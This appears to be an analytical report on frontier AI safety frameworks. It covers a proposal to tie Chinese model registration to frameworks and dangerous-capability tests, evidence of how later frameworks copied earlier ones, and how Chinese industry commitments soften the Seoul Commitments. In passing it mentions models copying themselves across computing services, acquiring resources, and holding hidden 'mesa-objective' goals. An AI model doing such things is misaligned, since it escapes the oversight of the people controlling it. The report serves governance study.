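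State rules therefore make a company framework largely unnecessary for political content, where the state specifies the tests and can refuse registration. Companies still need their own frameworks for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This could change if the mandatory agent standard sets firm limits or if CAC adds dangerous-capability tests to registration, but a company would still need internal rules for models it hasn't offered to the public.

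### Frameworks as emergency preparedness

Zhang and colleagues propose that China require both kinds of protection. They suggest adding two conditions for registration: a company must have a framework (which they call a frontier safety policy), and its model must pass tests for dangerous capabilities.

Zhang and colleagues base the idea on existing Chinese policy. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this definition consistent with the top level of China's natural disaster plan and with California's law.

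China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. The proposal puts company frameworks mainly in the first two.

| Phase | What AI developers and authorities would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds, plan safeguards for each, and open channels for reporting incidents |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, and look for models copying themselves across computing services |
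| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model, repair it, and inform the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame, update the framework, and practise with past cases |

The paper compares this approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. It calls for developers to choose their safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, when there is time to debate them.

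The change to the registration process would be modest. A company already submits documents about its data and monitoring, and would add a framework describing, at a minimum, several thresholds beyond the model's current ability and the safeguards for each. The company already tests for 31 risks, and would add tests for catastrophic ones, possibly using Shanghai AI Laboratory's set, and report the results. Regulators could let each company choose its own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at thresholds that the state sets. China could write these duties into a standard or, more securely, into a future AI law.

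The proposal has no widely known published reply, but it acknowledges several weaknesses. Frameworks work best against predictable and measurable dangers. They depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. Government control could make the rules rigid, and self-assessment could encourage companies to hide bad results.

A more serious objection seems to be that Anthropic retreated from its pause commitment while a California law requiring frameworks was already in force. Zhang and colleagues cite that retreat as a reason to put frameworks into law. If China copied California's law, a company could satisfy the regulator with thresholds it never expected to reach and rewrite them if it came close, so China would have more documents but its models would not necessarily be safer.

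It is also awkward to tie the duty to registration, which happens before a public launch, because a model can be dangerous in the laboratory months earlier. Chinese AI policy favours exemptions for open-source work, and if they applied here, the rule could miss the open-weight models whose release is hardest to reverse.

These objections apply more to requiring a framework than to requiring tests. If CAC required a biological or cyber test before registration, a company couldn't avoid it by writing a vaguer policy, and the regulator could withhold approval after a bad result. The state would need to choose the tests and passing scores, and update them as models improved. This raises the concern about rigidity, but TC260 already revises its guidance every year, and regulators could begin with risks that Chinese institutions already test for, such as hacking and hazardous biological knowledge.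 The framework would then only need to cover what the company does with a model before the regulator sees it.

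## What later frameworks took from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

G42, Naver and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote their frameworks after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and parts of all three later frameworks resemble the earlier ones. Some of the resemblance comes from copying and some from shared sources.

### A test for borrowing

Four kinds of evidence can suggest that one document drew on another, listed here from strongest to weakest:

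1. The issuer names a source or an adviser.
2. Both documents contain an unusual phrase or number that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently.
3. Both documents have the same structure, such as separate scales for deployment and security.
4. Both documents cover the same topics.

Shared topics are weak evidence that a later framework borrowed from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because the frameworks have common sources. Every signatory of the Seoul Commitments agreed to set thresholds, plan safeguards and explain what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. Two companies that kept this promise would produce similar documents even if neither had read the other's. Another common source is METR's example framework, which METR released into the public domain, so anyone can copy it without giving credit.

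Dates matter too, since a company can't have copied a phrase from a text that didn't yet exist.

Acknowledgement is a less reliable test of borrowing for Chinese documents. Singer argues that ideas in Chinese policy need distinctively Chinese roots to keep their legitimacy. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the UK-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Chinese drafters therefore have a reason not to name a foreign source, so their silence is only weak evidence that they had none.

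### How US developers copy one another

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google cited Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and METR's 2023 proposal, and thanked METR for its expertise. Anthropic, in turn, had modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, according to the August 2024 edition of METR's survey.

Microsoft copied more literally. These phrases come from Google's version 1.0 and from Microsoft's later framework, as METR reproduces it:

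| Google, version 1.0 | Microsoft |
|---|---|
| "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | The same 13 words |
| "hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | The same words without the comma |
| "Access Control List hygiene" | "access control list hygiene" |

The last phrase is ordinary security jargon and would prove nothing by itself. The first two could hardly match by chance.

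It is harder to tell who copied whom in another case. Magic refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's Version 2.2 has almost the same phrase without "compute". Magic had a policy by August 2024, before Version 2.2 came out, but Anthropic may have used the phrase in an earlier edition. Magic may also have had it first, or both may have taken it from someone else.

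Google's 2026 term "tracked capability levels" also resembles OpenAI's "Tracked Categories", but "tracked" is too common a word to show that Google borrowed it. Copying is normal among US developers, so it shouldn't count against G42 or Naver.

### G42 and its advisers

G42 says on its website that it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a non-profit that works on AI risk management and also scores companies' frameworks, including G42's. G42 wrote in its press release that the two organisations' insights "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". The National reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) that G42 started with an internal risk analysis, to which outside safety experts contributed.

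None of these accounts explains which provisions came from which adviser. The wording gives some clues:

| Subject | G42, February 2025 | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who gets help | "only introductory biology experience" | OpenAI, first version: "introductory undergraduate biology course" |
| New biological weapons | "substantially greater potential for damage" | Google, version 1.0: "an incident of high severity" |
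| Cyberattacks | "Automating powerful cyber offensive operations" | Google, version 1.0: "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" |
| Lowest safeguard level | "No novel mitigations required" | Google, version 1.0: "Status quo" |
| Highest security level | "concerted attempts with support from state programs" | Google, version 1.0: "well-funded adversaries" |

The biology threshold is the closest match. G42 and OpenAI both use a beginner's knowledge of biology as the measure, whereas Anthropic's Version 2.2 refers to an undergraduate science degree. G42's threshold also has the same two alternatives as OpenAI's 2023 High level: helping a beginner make a weapon or helping someone design a worse one. The other rows share ideas more than words, and none is as close as Microsoft's copying.

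G42's structure is closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. Version 1.0 of Google's framework had separate numbered scales for security (0 to 4) and deployment (0 to 3), and G42 has two scales from 1 to 4. Anthropic's first policy had a single series of safety levels, each covering both security and other measures. G42 also followed Google in holding back development when security is weak and release when deployment safeguards are weak.

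Google gave more engineering detail than G42. It listed measures for most levels, such as special workstations for staff with access to the weights, and compared its security levels with RAND's. G42's levels mainly describe the attacker a model should withstand. Google said the technical options for its highest deployment level were "currently an open research problem". G42 set a similarly ambitious goal at its own level 4, but the passage METR quotes does not include this caveat. The unsolved research problem may partly explain why G42 names no measures at that level.

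By version 3.0, Google had replaced the numbered deployment levels with a review of each model's safety case. G42 still has the older structure.

METR's influence is easiest to see in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for developers that are behind the leading companies. It has three provisions that G42 shares:

- A developer can sometimes clear a model by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that others have already tested.
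- Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data, may need separate evaluations and safeguards.
- An outside organisation audits compliance every year.

Annual audits are common, but the other two are unusual enough that the combination is good evidence. The template cites a paper from December 2024, so METR finished it at most about two months before G42 published, and possibly afterwards. G42 may have seen a draft, or METR may have reused advice it had given G42.

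G42 left out parts of the template. Under METR's halting rule, a developer also stops work on "other models of comparable or greater capabilities", whereas G42's rule covers only "the model". G42 also has no threshold for automated AI research, which METR and Google both listed as a danger, or for models that acquire resources and run copies of themselves, which had a threshold in Google's version 1.0.

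G42 promised in its press release to "modify system behaviors" if a model approached a threshold. This wording comes from Seoul, where the UK and Republic of Korea governments gave "modifying system behaviours" as an example of a safeguard. It only appears to be taken from US companies.

### Naver's sixfold rule

Naver published its first framework in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones. The two risks it covers, loss of control and misuse, are too general to show where Naver got them. Its schedule of testing every three months, or sooner if performance improves sixfold, is much more distinctive.

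Google had written in version 1.0 that it aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Effective compute is a measure of a model's performance that combines its size, training data, algorithmic improvements and computing power. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

Naver almost certainly adapted Google's rule. Both numbers match, and Google's definition explains how performance could improve sixfold. METR's later template instead uses a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months.

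Google planned to design its warning tests so that a model would trigger them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. It would repeat the tests at those same intervals so that a model should never go from safe to dangerous between two tests. For example, if a model with an effective compute of 10 units didn't trigger the warning, the dangerous level should be above 60 units, and Google would test again by the time the model reached 60.

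Naver kept Google's testing schedule but had no capability thresholds, so the schedule's safety margin was not tied to any dangerous level. Its rule was stricter than Google's in one respect, because Naver would test every three months even if it had not trained the system further, which could reveal problems that testers had missed.

The response matrix seems to be Naver's own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing like its division between general and special uses, or its option of releasing a special system only to authorised users. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments agreed to consider the context in which they deploy a model, which may have encouraged Naver to sort systems by use, but the commitments don't include this scheme. Naver moved further from the US frameworks in Version 2.0, when it adopted categories from South Korean law.

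### Three origins of the institute framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces "frontier" risks. It also uses their basic approach of testing for a dangerous capability and then restricting the model. The laboratory's yellow lines, which it calls "early warning indicators", serve much the same purpose as the "early warning evaluations" in version 1.0 of Google's framework.

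The red lines have a more mixed origin. The laboratory defines them as "intolerable thresholds", which is very close to the Seoul text. A red-zone result also has the same outcome as the last resort in that text, under which companies agree not to develop or deploy a model. But "red line" was already a familiar term in Chinese policy.

Other parts belong to general risk management and should not be credited to US AI companies just because those companies also use them. Identifying, evaluating and then reducing risks is a standard sequence in many industries, and "threat source" is an established term in information security.

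The institute's clearest contribution is the "AI-45° Law", which the laboratory attributes to a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. Under this law, safety should improve at the same rate as capability, so a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. No US framework in this comparison has an equivalent. The combination of environment, threat source and capability in the three-part analysis is also distinctive, although each part is familiar. The institute uses the common green, yellow and red risk ratings but adds a release rule to each.

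The laboratory also borrowed tools, running some of its tests on Inspect AI, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and others on OpenCompass, which a Chinese team developed. In its test for uncontrolled AI research, it looks for a "mesa-objective", a term Western alignment researchers coined for a hidden goal that a model acquires in training.

*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before any company had published a framework. The concern therefore didn't come entirely from abroad, though international meetings and statements later gave the subject more legitimacy in China.

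### The industry commitments and the Seoul text

AI Frontiers concluded that the Chinese industry commitments "largely mirror global industry promises". Singer found "sometimes identical language" and thought the Seoul Commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. Chinese companies could have known the Seoul text, because the summit's organisers approached them beforehand.

The table compares the Seoul text with the December 2024 commitments from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). Roman numerals refer to numbered clauses.

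| Seoul Commitments | Industry commitments | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: publish a framework by the next summit | None | Dropped |
| I: assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | I and II: manage risks throughout development and deployment, and test before release or update | Kept |
| II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | I: define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Softened |
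| III: explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | I: outline measures for identifying and reducing risks | Softened |
| IV: set out what happens above a threshold and, in the extreme, don't develop or deploy | None | Dropped |
| V: keep improving the ability to carry out I–IV | VI: advance research on frontier safety and security | Softened |
| VI: assign roles, responsibilities and resources | I: name a leader and set up specialised teams | Kept, with more detail |
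| VII: be open with the public and share more with trusted actors, including governments | V: disclose safety measures and models' limitations | Kept for the public; governments not named |
| VIII: explain how outsiders help to assess risks and compliance | Introduction: accept oversight by "all stakeholders" | Softened |
| None | I: take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects | Added |
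| None | III: detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and protect users' privacy | Added |
| Introduction: protect unreleased model weights | IV: test infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents | Changed to cover infrastructure |

The Chinese and Seoul commitments are closest in wording where Seoul's introduction lists practices that companies should already follow. For example, the Seoul signatories agree to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese signatories promise information about "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to use AI to help solve society's greatest problems.

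Both texts include red-teaming, but for different dangers. The Seoul signatories look for "severe and novel threats", while the Chinese signatories prioritize how well large models understand, reason and make decisions, and how they perform in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep the Chinese promise without testing whether its model helps someone make a weapon.

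The Chinese text omits two of Seoul's listed practices: rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video. The second omission matters less now that Chinese rules require such content to be labelled.

The similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks. The British and Korean governments called their list "current best practices", so some phrases in both texts may come from an earlier source. The comparison also relies on an English translation of the Chinese text, and a translator who knew the Seoul Commitments might have echoed their wording. Singer's conclusion is still persuasive, because so many of the promises correspond and the Chinese text appeared only seven months after the Seoul Commitments.

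"Largely mirror" is therefore fair as a count of clauses, but the most important difference is that the Chinese drafters left out or softened the provisions that create a frontier safety framework: the promise to publish one, the thresholds for intolerable risk and the duty to stop. They kept much of the advice on running a responsible AI company. Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

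Z.ai signed the commitments at Seoul, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.ai were also among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments, under the names Shanghai Xiyu and Beijing Zero One Everything. All three companies therefore agreed to set thresholds and publish a framework, but none was on METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published one.

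### What a borrowed provision is worth

Borrowing a threshold can save a developer months of work, because someone else has already thought about how a model could cause harm and which capability would matter. But the developer still needs people to run the tests and executives who will act on the results. Naver adopted Google's testing interval but not the thresholds that made it useful. Shanghai AI Laboratory used borrowed ideas and software to test 18 models.

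The original provision may also be untested. Google called version 1.0 of its framework "exploratory and based on preliminary research" and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. Naver adapted the schedule before then.

Commitments with borrowed wording can still lead to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the Chinese industry alliance made recommendations and drew up a voluntary pledge. According to Singer, these became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could also become a basis for regulation, but regulators would have to add the missing thresholds.

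Developers have also not copied many of the best provisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54%. No company had adopted all of these stronger commitments. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the combined best score was 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance should be one of the easier parts to copy because other industries have long experience with it, but a company that copies it has to give someone the power to delay its products.

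Borrowing also makes agreement between the frameworks less informative. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks, and most include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several of the nine companies worked from the same few texts, and G42 had METR's help, so they did not all arrive at these thresholds independently. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR overlooked a danger in 2023 and 2024, the companies that followed them probably overlooked it too.
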